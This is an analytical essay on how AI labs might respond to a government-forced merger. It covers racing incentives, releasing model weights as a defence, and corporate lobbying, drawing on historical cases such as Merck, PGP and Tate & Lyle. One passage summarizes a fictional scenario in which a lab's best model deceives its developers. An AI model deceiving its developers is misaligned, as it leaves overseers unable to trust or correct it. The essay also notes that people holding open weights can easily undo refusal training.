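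Gan acknowledges the model's limits. Each lab keeps the same research share throughout, so it cannot speed up when a rival pulls ahead. Safety spending is fixed, the model omits income from customers, and computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do. The numbers are illustrative. It is hard to imagine any company devoting only 0.06 percent of its computing power to better models for almost six years, so the direction of the results is more useful than their size.

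### What the government would select on

None of the bills in Congress names a lead lab or sets out how to choose one. If the labs expected officials to choose one, they would compete on whatever they thought those officials cared about.

Capability is the obvious criterion because officials can compare models on public tests, but it would also reward speed. A lab that delayed a training run to improve its security, as Anthropic did, might lose its chance of leading the merged entity. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes the principle that policy should not systematically put more cautious labs at a disadvantage. In Gan's model, if a head start counted half as much toward the prize, three racing labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capabilities rather than 50, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

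If the government chose the lead company on security, labs would put their effort into something more useful. Forethought suggests that companies might be willing to meet very high government security standards because so much money is at stake. The chance to lead the merged company would give them another reason. Better security would also protect the losing labs' weights until the merger. But officials can count audits and certificates more easily than they can tell whether a skilled attacker could get in, so labs might compete to collect those instead. Labs would also have a reason to hide the kind of incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026.

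A government might care most about obedience when it chooses which company will absorb the others. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave the company until February 27, 2026 to allow unrestricted military use of its model Claude, according to ExoBrain (2026). A lab that expected the most compliant company to win would drop its restrictions before anyone forced it to. But the reason to win is to stay free to work in its own way, and a lab that gave up its principles to win would already have lost some of that freedom. Anthropic might compete less hard on obedience than a lab with fewer objections to military work.

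Officials could also favor a company they already know. Defense contracts alone would not distinguish the leading labs, since Chatham House reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with the Defense Department by 2025. Lobbying and hiring well-connected people might then improve a lab's chances more than research would. Competing this way would probably be safer than racing to train the most capable model, although it could put the wrong lab in charge of the merged entity.

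### If one lab is already clearly ahead

Labs may not compete if everyone can see which of them will win. A trailing lab would have little reason to spend billions on a slim chance of winning, and might prefer to join the leader while it still had something to offer.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, describes a merger of American AI companies into the leading one, OpenBrain, which controls 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. In August 2027 the White House draws up a contingency plan to take the trailing American companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain discovers that its best model is deceiving its developers and replaces it with a safer, less capable one, and its Chinese rival starts to catch up.

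In November the president makes a deal with the other companies' leaders, who want to keep some power and do not trust OpenBrain's safety record. He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which then has half of the world's total. The trailing companies accept token payments and do not sue. In return, their leaders and many of their staff join OpenBrain, and executives from the merged companies share an oversight committee with government officials.

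The scenario illustrates how trailing labs might come to support a merger, but it is not evidence that they would. The AI Futures Project presents it as a best guess about the future, not a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group instead called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

A real merger might also yield less computing power than the fictional one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the frontier labs do not yet have most of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. To gather half of the world's total, a government would probably need cooperation from the cloud companies as well as the labs.

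Contest theory supports part of the argument about a clear leader. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), a paper on competitions between online workers, gives a formula for Tullock's lottery when the prize is worth more to some rivals than to others. The same formula works for labs that make different amounts of progress per dollar. Suppose one of the four labs in the earlier example makes five times as much progress per dollar as each of the others, and the gap between winning and losing is still $100 billion. The leader then spends about $15 billion and each follower about $6 billion, for a total of about $33 billion, which is less than half of what four equal labs would spend.

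Each follower has a 6 percent chance of winning. After paying for that chance, it is only about $400 million better off than if it had accepted defeat. A slightly better offer to losing labs that stopped competing would make stopping the better financial choice. A fifth lab with a tenth of the leader's productivity would not compete at all. But under the formula, at least two labs always compete, however strong the leader's position.

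How the losers are treated affects which labs try hardest. *Player strength and effort in contests* finds that stronger players make more effort than weaker ones when only the winner gets a prize, but less effort when everyone except the last gets one. If the government chose a single lead lab, the frontrunner would try hardest. If it offered seats in the merged entity to all but the weakest lab, the frontrunner could ease off while the labs near the bottom rushed to qualify, as Honda did when it hurried out its first cars.

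Probably no lab has a large enough lead to discourage the others. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and in Gan's model a full year's lead gives the frontrunner only a 55 percent chance of the prize. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects the gaps to matter more as AI begins to speed up its own development, because small companies will struggle to compete with giant data centers and training runs. If he is right, trailing labs may eventually want to join the leader. Until then, expecting a merger gives each of them a reason to try to take the lead, and the race could be most intense shortly before one lab pulls away.

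The rivalry might also continue after the merger. Forethought points out that teams can race each other inside a single project, and a merged lab would start with several teams that were recently competitors. Their leaders could still compete for control of the next model, as the executives on OpenBrain's committee might.

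## Giving technology away as a defence

A lab that expects to lose the contest to lead a merged entity could make winning less valuable by publishing the model weights that the winner would otherwise control. No leading lab has published its best model to escape a takeover, but other companies and individuals have given valuable technology away. The drug company Merck may have done so partly to limit its rivals' profits, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann did so to act before a law he feared could pass. Meta's open models give other companies a reason to oppose restrictions on AI.

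### Merck's free gene database

In the early 1990s two young companies, Human Genome Sciences and Incyte, began sequencing human genes in bulk, keeping the data private and applying for patents. Much of the data consisted of short fragments, which are enough to identify a gene. Large drug companies feared they would have to pay whoever had sequenced a gene first, according to *The science commons in health research* (Cook-Deegan, 2006). SmithKline Beecham responded by agreeing to pay Human Genome Sciences $125 million over three years for exclusive rights to its database (Eisenberg, 1996).

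Merck was about two years behind. In September 1994 it announced that it would pay Washington University in St. Louis to sequence gene fragments and publish the sequences immediately. Merck kept no rights to the data and got no early access to it. The project cost Merck less than $10 million. By early 1996 it had released more than 220,000 sequences, over three-quarters of the human gene fragments in the main public database of such sequences, according to Human Genome News' *Collaborations Multiply Research, Commercial Benefits* (1996).

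Publication can block a patent because an inventor cannot patent something that someone else has already disclosed. A company that is too slow to win patents can still publish to try to stop its rivals from getting them. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, suggests that this may be why the laggards in gene-sequencing races often praised the public domain more than the leaders did.

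Merck never said this was its aim. It said that anything that advanced basic medical research was good for Merck. An Incyte executive told BioWorld that Merck wanted to "play the role of spoiler", but he worked for a competitor. Cook-Deegan lists four likely motives: blocking patents, gaining goodwill among academic scientists, getting good publicity, and being able to pay through a non-profit arm, which did not have to show shareholders a return. The SNP Consortium, a group of drug companies and other backers founded in 1999, mapped common one-letter differences in human DNA and openly stated that it wanted to keep them free of other people's patents.

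Merck's project did limited damage to its rivals. Human Genome Sciences' shares fell about 8 percent on the day of the announcement, but several genomics companies dismissed the move as too late, according to BioCentury's *Merck's move met with disdain* (1994). By mid-1996 ten drug companies had subscribed to Incyte's database, reportedly for more than $160 million in total. SmithKline had agreed to share the Human Genome Sciences database with four other companies for $140 million, more than it had paid for access.

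The late start hurt Merck because its rivals had already filed patent applications, which would take priority over anything it published later. The patent office kept granting patents on full-length genes, and by 2000 Eisenberg thought Merck's strategy was unlikely to stop these patents. But the private data became less scarce, and BioCentury's *HGSI's gene database deadline* later questioned whether the Human Genome Sciences database would still attract partners when so much data was public.

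Publishing can strengthen a rival that keeps its own work secret. In an example from Eisenberg, a university publishes the sequence of half a gene. A company that has secretly sequenced the other half combines the two and applies for a patent on the whole gene. The SNP Consortium guarded against this by filing patent applications, which fixed the date of its discoveries, and by publishing the discoveries only after it had mapped them. It then gave up the patents.

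A lab that published its weights would hurt its rivals more by giving their customers a free alternative than by blocking patents. But the rivals could study its model while keeping theirs private. The release would work as a defence only if the rivals' lost sales outweighed what they learned from the model.

### Commoditizing a complement

Merck could gain from free gene data even if the data blocked no patents, because it sold drugs rather than data. University scientists with free access to the data would find more targets for new drugs, and Merck expected to develop enough of those drugs to justify the cost.

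Businesspeople call this strategy "commoditize your complement". Two products are complements if customers use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, customers buy more of the other or will pay more for it. A company that sells ink can therefore profit by giving away printers.

AI models and computing power are complements too. Suppose nobody will pay $100 a month for an AI service, but one more customer signs up for each dollar the price falls below that. A lab charges each customer $40 for the model. A cloud company supplies the computing, which costs it $20 per customer, and sets whatever price earns it the most. Then somebody releases an equally good model for free.

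| | Model costs $40 | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's best price for computing | $40 | $60 |
| Total price to the customer | $80 | $60 |
| Customers | 20 | 40 |
| Cloud company's monthly profit | $400 | $1,600 |
| Lab's monthly revenue from the model | $800 | $0 |

The cloud company's profit quadruples, so it could spend up to $1,200 a month providing the free model and still come out ahead. It would gain less if it had to compete with other cloud companies, because they would push down the price of computing and customers would keep more of the benefit.

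Chip makers gain in the same way, since every free model needs chips to run. The largest cloud companies have mixed interests, because they can rent out computing power to run free models but also resell closed ones, including Anthropic's. A trailing lab with few paying customers has little revenue to lose by giving its model away, and it may gain users and attention.

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models, so they are in the same position as the lab in the table. *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* says that an innovator's profits depend mainly on how well it can protect its invention and on the specialized assets that go with it. A lab that publishes its weights gives up most of that protection and has to earn its money from other assets, such as data centers, but Anthropic rents much of its computing power from other companies.

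A lab can limit the loss by publishing only part of what it has. Celera, a company that raced the public project to sequence the human genome, promised to make the raw sequence free. Its paying customers would get the data earlier, along with annotations and software. An AI lab could similarly publish an older model and sell access to its newest one.

### Meta's open and closed models

Meta now does something similar. It makes most of its money from advertising, so it has less to lose from free models than OpenAI or Anthropic. From 2023 it published the weights of its Llama models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly argued for openness. But in 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

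Meta partly reversed course on August 10, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day criticizing American restrictions that he said benefited foreign labs.

The larger model followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, and the ranking in the title is Meta's own claim. Meta kept its newest model closed. According to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*, Meta had announced that model only days earlier and said it rivaled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

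Meta's open releases mean that many other companies, and any developer who builds a product on the models, would lose something if Congress restricted open weights. Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* lists AMD, Arm, Dell, Intel and Nvidia as partners that helped make Muse Glimmer run efficiently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer the Muse Spark Open weights through their cloud services, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

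Zuckerberg's essay recommended, among other things, that the US government reduce the barriers American developers face in obtaining training data. It also set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied for government help against rivals that train on the output of the two companies' models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. He could make the same argument against merging the labs.

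Meta also had commercial reasons to return to openness. Nolan suggests it may have wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The alliance looks more commercial than political so far, since helping a model run faster does not commit a chip maker to lobbying for it. Potential allies also have reason to be cautious, because Meta has closed its best model once and could do so again.

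### The launches after the June 2026 directive

In June 2026, other developers released models within days of the US export directive that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a license that lets any company download the model and run it on its own machines. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana launched Fugu Ultra. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that "None of this was coincidence" and describe all three launches as responses to the directive.

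This is the commentators' interpretation, and the only developer they quote is Sakana, which advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". That phrase refers to export controls in general, not to the directive. The commentators say Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 on a promise of borderless access, but they quote neither Z.ai nor Rio's government on its reasons. They also do not say that Fugu Ultra is an open-weight model. Large models take a long time to train, so the directive could have affected GLM-5.2's launch date or sales pitch but not the decision to build it.

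The developers had good reason to release open models even without the directive. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the Chinese models' share at about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

The defense contractor Palantir also urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Palantir sells software that customers can use with AI models, so cheaper models would help its sales.

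The directive did not restrict Z.ai, Rio or Sakana. If they were responding to it, they were trying to win customers from a restricted competitor, not to protect their technology from their own governments.

### Publishing PGP before Congress could act

Zimmermann did fear his own government. In 1991 he was a software consultant in Boulder, Colorado, working on a program to let ordinary people encrypt their email. That year a Senate crime bill, S. 266, included a clause saying that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read messages when the law authorized it. The clause was a "sense of Congress" statement, which expresses an opinion and has no legal force, but Zimmermann recalls in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that he saw it as a sign of what was coming.

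Phil Zimmermann put aside his plans for a business, worked day and night for months, and released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for free in June 1991. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he says in Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, he says that the bill led him to publish the program and that protests by civil libertarians and industry groups defeated the clause shortly afterward.

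Zimmermann had more trouble with an existing rule, under which the United States treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Somebody put PGP on the internet, and it was soon available in London and Moscow, according to Reason's *Code Blues* (1994). Customs agents questioned Zimmermann in February 1993. That September a subpoena demanded records of PGP's international distribution since June 1991, and the case went to a federal grand jury, according to the mailing-list message *PGP Customs investigation subpoena* (1993). In a court declaration published by EFF, a digital-rights group, Zimmermann says that customs officials detained him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and refused him a lawyer while they questioned him.

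Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. According to McCullagh (1996), one of them warned against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export". Zimmermann's lawyer suggested in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996) that Zimmermann might have broken no law. He also suggested that the government might have feared a court would rule that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. The case never went to trial, so it settled none of these questions. A lab that published its weights after the government had restricted them could face a similar investigation.

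The investigation did not stop PGP from spreading, and Zimmermann thinks the publicity may have made it more popular. He also published the complete source code as a book, which readers could scan back into a computer. He reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book, and officials had already allowed the export of a book by Bruce Schneier that contained encryption code. In late 1999 the Clinton administration dropped most of the export restrictions. Zimmermann credits the spread of PGP, years of public protest and industry pressure, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

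Zimmermann's helpers faced risks too. In the 1994 preface, he left out the name of one volunteer, Hal Finney, because Finney lived within easy reach of American prosecutors. But volunteers around the world kept improving PGP, and by 1994 they had replaced nearly all of Zimmermann's original code. Volunteers could not maintain a frontier model in the same way, because training its successor would cost far more than they could afford.

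### A leading lab facing a takeover

Merck and Meta were both behind their rivals when they gave technology away, and Zimmermann had plans for a business but no large company to lose. A leading lab would give up much more by doing the same. In the earlier example of a $100 billion firm under threat of seizure, the owners still had $57 billion at stake if they expected 40 percent compensation, or $29 billion if they expected none. Publishing the firm's main product would put much of that at risk.

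Publishing the weights costs the owners less as the takeover approaches. On the last day, they can lose only their compensation, which is $40 billion in the example, or nothing if the state does not plan to pay. A lab that cared only about money would therefore keep its weights private for as long as possible and publish them at the end, if at all.

Even then, a company would need a reason to publish, and it might have one if it expected to lose its lab but keep a related business. If a merger took Google DeepMind but left Google its data centers and chips, publishing DeepMind's best model for free could bring Google's cloud business more customers. xAI rents computing power to Anthropic, so it might gain similarly if it kept its data centers. But a government that wanted the merged entity to have as much computing power as possible would probably take the data centers too. OpenAI and Anthropic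 depend more on selling access to their models and have less other business to protect.

Founders who care about who controls AI might publish for reasons closer to Zimmermann's. But Zimmermann wrote his program himself and could release it without asking anyone. The leaders of a listed company such as Anthropic would probably need the board's approval to give away its most valuable asset, and shareholders could sue. A single researcher could post the weights without permission as quickly as Zimmermann released his program, but the weights would be the company's property.

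## Whether releasing model weights would defeat a consolidation

If a lab published its weights the day before a merger, the government would still get the data centers, a copy of the model and any staff who stayed. Whether the release defeated the merger would depend on what officials wanted from the merger. The Sanders bill is meant to share the profits of AI with the public. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a project under direct US government control. Such a project would probably aim to reach advanced AI before America's adversaries, but she recommends that its leaders keep the option of stopping if they cannot make the technology safe.

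| Aim of the merger | Effect of publishing the best model first | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Public revenue | Weakens it | Until a clearly better model is on sale, or longer if customers don't need one |
| Slower pace | Weakens it, and could ruin a long pause | Longer if the merged project slows down |
| Keeping dangerous abilities scarce | Ruins it for every ability the model has | Permanently |
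| Pooling resources | Leaves it intact, but shrinks the lead over foreign labs | Probably months |
| State access | Leaves it intact, but ends exclusive access | Permanently |

These entries are inferences from how open models have fared, since no leading lab has released the weights of its best model ahead of a takeover.

The government would still have access to the model after a release because officials could download it like anyone else. A release might even give the Pentagon what Anthropic refused it in February 2026. Its engineers could retrain the model to accept military tasks it now declines, although the license might forbid this.

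Releasing model weights would not stop a merged project from pooling chips and researchers, because copying a file takes neither away. But one of Forethought's arguments for pooling is that it could lengthen the West's lead over China, and Chinese labs could study a published American model as closely as anyone else.

### What the weights leave out

A company that downloaded a leading model could run it, sell access to it and train it further. It would not get the training data, the engineers, the computing capacity or the results of failed experiments. It could therefore offer the current model within days but would struggle to build the next one.

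The weights do reveal something about how the lab works. Other developers can see the model's structure and distill it by training their own models on its answers. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. A lab can limit how many questions customers ask a closed model, but it loses that control once it releases the weights.

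Further training can also turn a published model into a different product. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

Running a frontier-scale model takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, Latent Space (2026) reports. It uses only some of them for each piece of text, but the computers running it need quick access to all of them. At two bytes each, the parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes, which would require 30 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes and require eight such chips. Users' conversations would need additional memory. A commenter on *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* expects models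 in the class of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra to need larger linked systems or newer memory.

Many mid-sized companies could afford eight chips, but serving the public takes far more. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. A merged entity with several labs' data centers would be well placed to serve large numbers of customers, even if those customers wanted the model whose weights one of the labs had released.

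People who only want to use a published model can rent the hardware by the task. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long test run that cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost an estimated $46 on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models got less far. The hardware therefore limits who can offer a model at scale much more than who can use it.

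### How fast a released model falls behind

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a lab released the weights of the world's best model and the best score kept rising at that rate, the released model would trail by about 3.5 points after three months and 7 points after six.

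A 3.5-point gap is about the margin of error on a single model's score, so the published model would be close to the best for its first few months. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. The published model would take about seven months to fall 8 points behind.

Eight points in four months is faster than 14 points a year. The frontier rose unusually quickly in that period, from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. At that pace, a published model would fall 8 points behind in a little over five months.

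Developers of other open models would probably reach the same level before long, so a release would mainly make that capability openly available sooner. The open model Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed in March. The true gap between open and closed models may be wider than these scores show. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which are harder for developers to train for.

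China may also make open models scarcer. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list and immediately began requiring companies to register such exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft's thresholds for AI models include two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten. Kimi K3 already exceeds the size threshold. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba has since unveiled its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models, an American lab's release would bring the date forward by much more than four months.

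### What the public would lose in revenue

Once the weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition between these companies pushes the price toward the cost of computing. The merged entity could still earn money from its data centers, but not much from its monopoly on the published model.

How much the owners lose depends on whether customers will pay for a model better than the released one. The firm in the earlier example is worth $100 billion and earns $10 billion a year. If a release wiped out its profit for six months, until a new model restored it, the owners would lose about $5 billion. If many customers decided that the free model was good enough and profits fell permanently by a fifth, they would lose $20 billion.

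Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects something closer to the second outcome. Scientific American quotes his warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that his position is inconsistent. Customers will keep paying for frontier models, and investors will keep funding them, as long as those models stay valuable. If customers switch to free models instead, they have decided that the best model isn't worth the extra money.

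The evidence so far suggests that many customers pay for models that are a few months ahead. Anthropic reached more than $65 billion in annualized revenue even though GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought in that money, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

Uren cites a congressional report that seems to support the opposite view. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 60 percent of the tokens (chunks of text a model processes) in American requests on OpenRouter. But according to the same report, US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that ratio, 60 percent of the tokens would account for only about 5 percent of the spending. The real share is probably higher, because most price differences are smaller and OpenRouter does not count models companies run on their own machines.

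None of these customers could choose a free model as good as the best paid one. If a lab released the weights of the leading model, customers would have that choice for the first few months, so the release could affect prices more than open models have so far.

If Ball is right about investment, publishing the weights could cause the takeover it was meant to prevent. Schneier and Sanders want the state to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, and a free rival to the labs' best products would give investors a reason to leave.

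### If the merged project slows down

A published model falls behind only if somebody builds a better one. A government that merged the labs to slow them down would therefore keep the published model near the frontier for longer.

| Time since release | Frontier gains 14 points a year | Frontier gains 7 points a year | Frontier stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points behind | 1.75 points behind | Level |
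| 6 months | 7 points behind | 3.5 points behind | Level |
| 12 months | 14 points behind | 7 points behind | Level |

The table assumes that nobody improves the published model. In practice other developers would train it further, and some might overtake a project that had stopped.

Releasing model weights could eliminate the extra time that a merger was meant to provide. Suppose the best foreign models are 8 points behind and gain 14 points a year. If a merged project stopped training, they would catch up in about seven months. But if an American lab had published its best model before the merger, foreign developers could start from that model, and the seven months would be gone. The government would then have to choose between resuming its own training and letting others take the lead.

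This calculation probably overestimates how fast foreign labs would progress. They may learn a good deal from new American models, which would stop coming, and following a leader is usually easier than advancing the frontier. They would also need enough chips to train a better model. In the United States, a government that controlled most of the large data centers could stop anyone else from using them for a major training run.

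A release could slow AI down. In Gan's model, open publication removes much of the reason to race, but only if every lab publishes. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", and points out that commentators like him have an incentive to play down the best open models. If open models sharply reduced investment in frontier AI, they would slow every lab that depended on investors, but state-funded projects, including China's, could continue.

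### Abilities that stay dangerous

An old model may be worth little to a customer who can buy a better one, but it can still be used to do as much harm as when it was released, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, fix weak safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all these options once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not make up for this loss, because people who have the weights can often easily undo the training.

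Built-in refusals did little to hinder AISI when it tested two leading open models in 2026, and they have not hindered criminals much either. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

The harm a release does depends partly on how soon open models would have gained the same abilities anyway. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Defenders would lose that time if a lab published a leading model's weights.

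AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. According to Ding and Anderson, the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot have both reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. If others do the same, an American release of model weights could make an ability public years before anyone else would have.

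Some dangers fade because defenders can repair the software that a model knows how to attack, but repairs take time to reach users. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Vulnerability to biological threats would be harder to fix. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models' biological abilities to reach a harmful level soon.

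A merger meant to keep AI abilities scarce would fail for any model whose weights a lab had already released. It could still keep the next model closed, which matters more if that model is much more dangerous.

### Who could decide to publish

A lab's board would normally have to approve releasing the weights. Directors of a Delaware company owe it duties of care and loyalty, and courts usually defer to their business decisions if they are well informed and have no conflict of interest. But shareholders could argue that directors who gave away the company's main product just before the state paid for it had wasted the company's property. That argument would be weaker if the state planned to pay nothing.

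Anthropic's directors have somewhat more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation, so they must weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' returns. They would still have to explain how a release served the public, which would be difficult because the company has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organizations for defensive security work. The founders could not simply overrule the board, because a trust elects most of the directors.

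The company would also still have to pay its bills after a release. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue already falls slightly short of what it owes over the next year. If competition from the free model cut that revenue by a fifth, it would lose about $14 billion a year. If the takeover then fell through, the company would have given away its best model and might struggle to pay for the computing power to train another.

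Before the government acts, export rules probably would not stop a lab from publishing its weights. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far not needed export licenses. The White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would outlaw a release within hours, because a lab cannot publish weights to the world while keeping them from foreigners. Willfully breaking the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison. A lab could argue that the order violated its right to free speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech at all. A standstill order could also forbid publication.

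Anthropic's response in June suggests that its leaders would not release model weights if ordered not to. They chose to work with the government rather than go to court, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and changed the company's privacy policy so it could collect users' nationality.

Founders who care about safety have a further reason not to release weights. Many of them share the aim that a release would damage most, which is keeping dangerous abilities scarce. They might fear a government monopoly enough to publish anyway, but they would be accepting a permanent risk of misuse to prevent it. A founder who mainly distrusts concentrated power would find the choice easier.

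An employee acting alone could release the weights without persuading a board or worrying about the company's debts. But the weights are a trade secret, and stealing one is a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically. An employee who posted the weights for free might dispute that intent, though every company that sold access to the model would benefit. The lab could also sue the employee, and if an export order were in force, prosecutors could bring a separate charge for violating it.

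Promising generous compensation would do little to deter such a person, but better security at the lab might.

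## Political resistance by the companies

A lab can fight a takeover politically without giving up any of its other options, since it can keep training models and keep its weights private. Companies threatened with a takeover have usually tried to delay it, raise its price, recruit others who would lose from it, or offer the government a smaller concession. The table applies each method to the earlier example of a firm that would be worth $100 billion without any threat. The effect sizes are assumptions, chosen only to make the methods comparable.

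| Method | Assumed effect | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 25 percent yearly chance of seizure, 40 percent compensation | $57 billion |
| Delay | No seizure for two years, then the same risk as before | $65 billion |
| Higher price | Compensation rises to 60 percent | $71 billion |
| Recruiting opponents | Yearly chance falls to 15 percent | $64 billion |
| Smaller concession | Owners give the state 5 percent of the firm, and the yearly chance falls to 15 percent | $61 billion |

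The table understates the value of delay if an election might replace the government before the two years are up. Delay also suits founders who care more about control than money, since a higher price wouldn't make up for losing control.

### Mr Cube

By 1949 Britain's Labour government had nationalized coal and the railways. *Right-Wing Pressure Groups and the Anti-Union ‘Movement’ in Britain* (Mustchin, 2019) describes a policy statement from that year, in effect a draft manifesto, in which the government proposed nationalizing sugar refining too. The main target was Tate & Lyle, which refined 53 percent of the country's sugar, according to a letter in The Spectator's *Propaganda and the Election* (1950).

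The directors first asked Labour's policy committee to meet a deputation, but it refused. On September 15, 1949, the shareholders resolved that the board should do "everything in their power" against the plan. These details are on record because the campaign led to a tax dispute, which the House of Lords decided in *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1954).

Tate & Lyle gave its campaign to Aims of Industry, a pressure group that industrialists had founded in 1942 to oppose state intervention. TIME reported that the company sold two million cartons of sugar a day and could print "Tate, Not State" on them. In July 1949 the company introduced Mr Cube, a cartoon sugar lump with a sword. *Mr Cube*, a 2022 local-history post, repeats a campaign strategist's later explanation that a cartoon could get away with saying outrageous things, which left the directors free to argue in a more dignified way. The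 company gave housewives 100,000 ration-book holders with Mr Cube on them. The broadcaster Richard Dimbleby interviewed contented refinery workers, and according to Mustchin, the company distributed the interviews in a film and on four million records.

Tate & Lyle's campaign may have been cheap. The company claimed a tax deduction of £15,339 for it, or about £400,000 in 2018 money at the rate Mustchin uses for another sum. The claim covers only one tax year, so the full cost was probably higher. The House of Lords allowed the deduction because the company had spent the money to preserve its business.

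In the February 1950 election, Labour's majority fell from about 145 seats to five. The new government's program did not include nationalizing sugar, and neither did Labour's 1951 manifesto. *Tate & Lyle's Mr. Cube* (2013) quotes the historian David Kynaston, who calls the company's campaign "astonishingly effective". Noon's *Goodbye, Mr Cube* describes the character as a symbol of electoral setback for Labour.

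Neither verdict separates Mr Cube's effect from that of rationing and austerity, which gave voters other reasons to turn against the government. With a majority of five, Labour would have struggled to nationalize anything controversial. Elections were also close enough for almost any influence to look decisive. In 1951 a swing of only 0.9 percent removed Labour from office, as Crowcroft and Theakston point out in *The end of the Attlee Government*.

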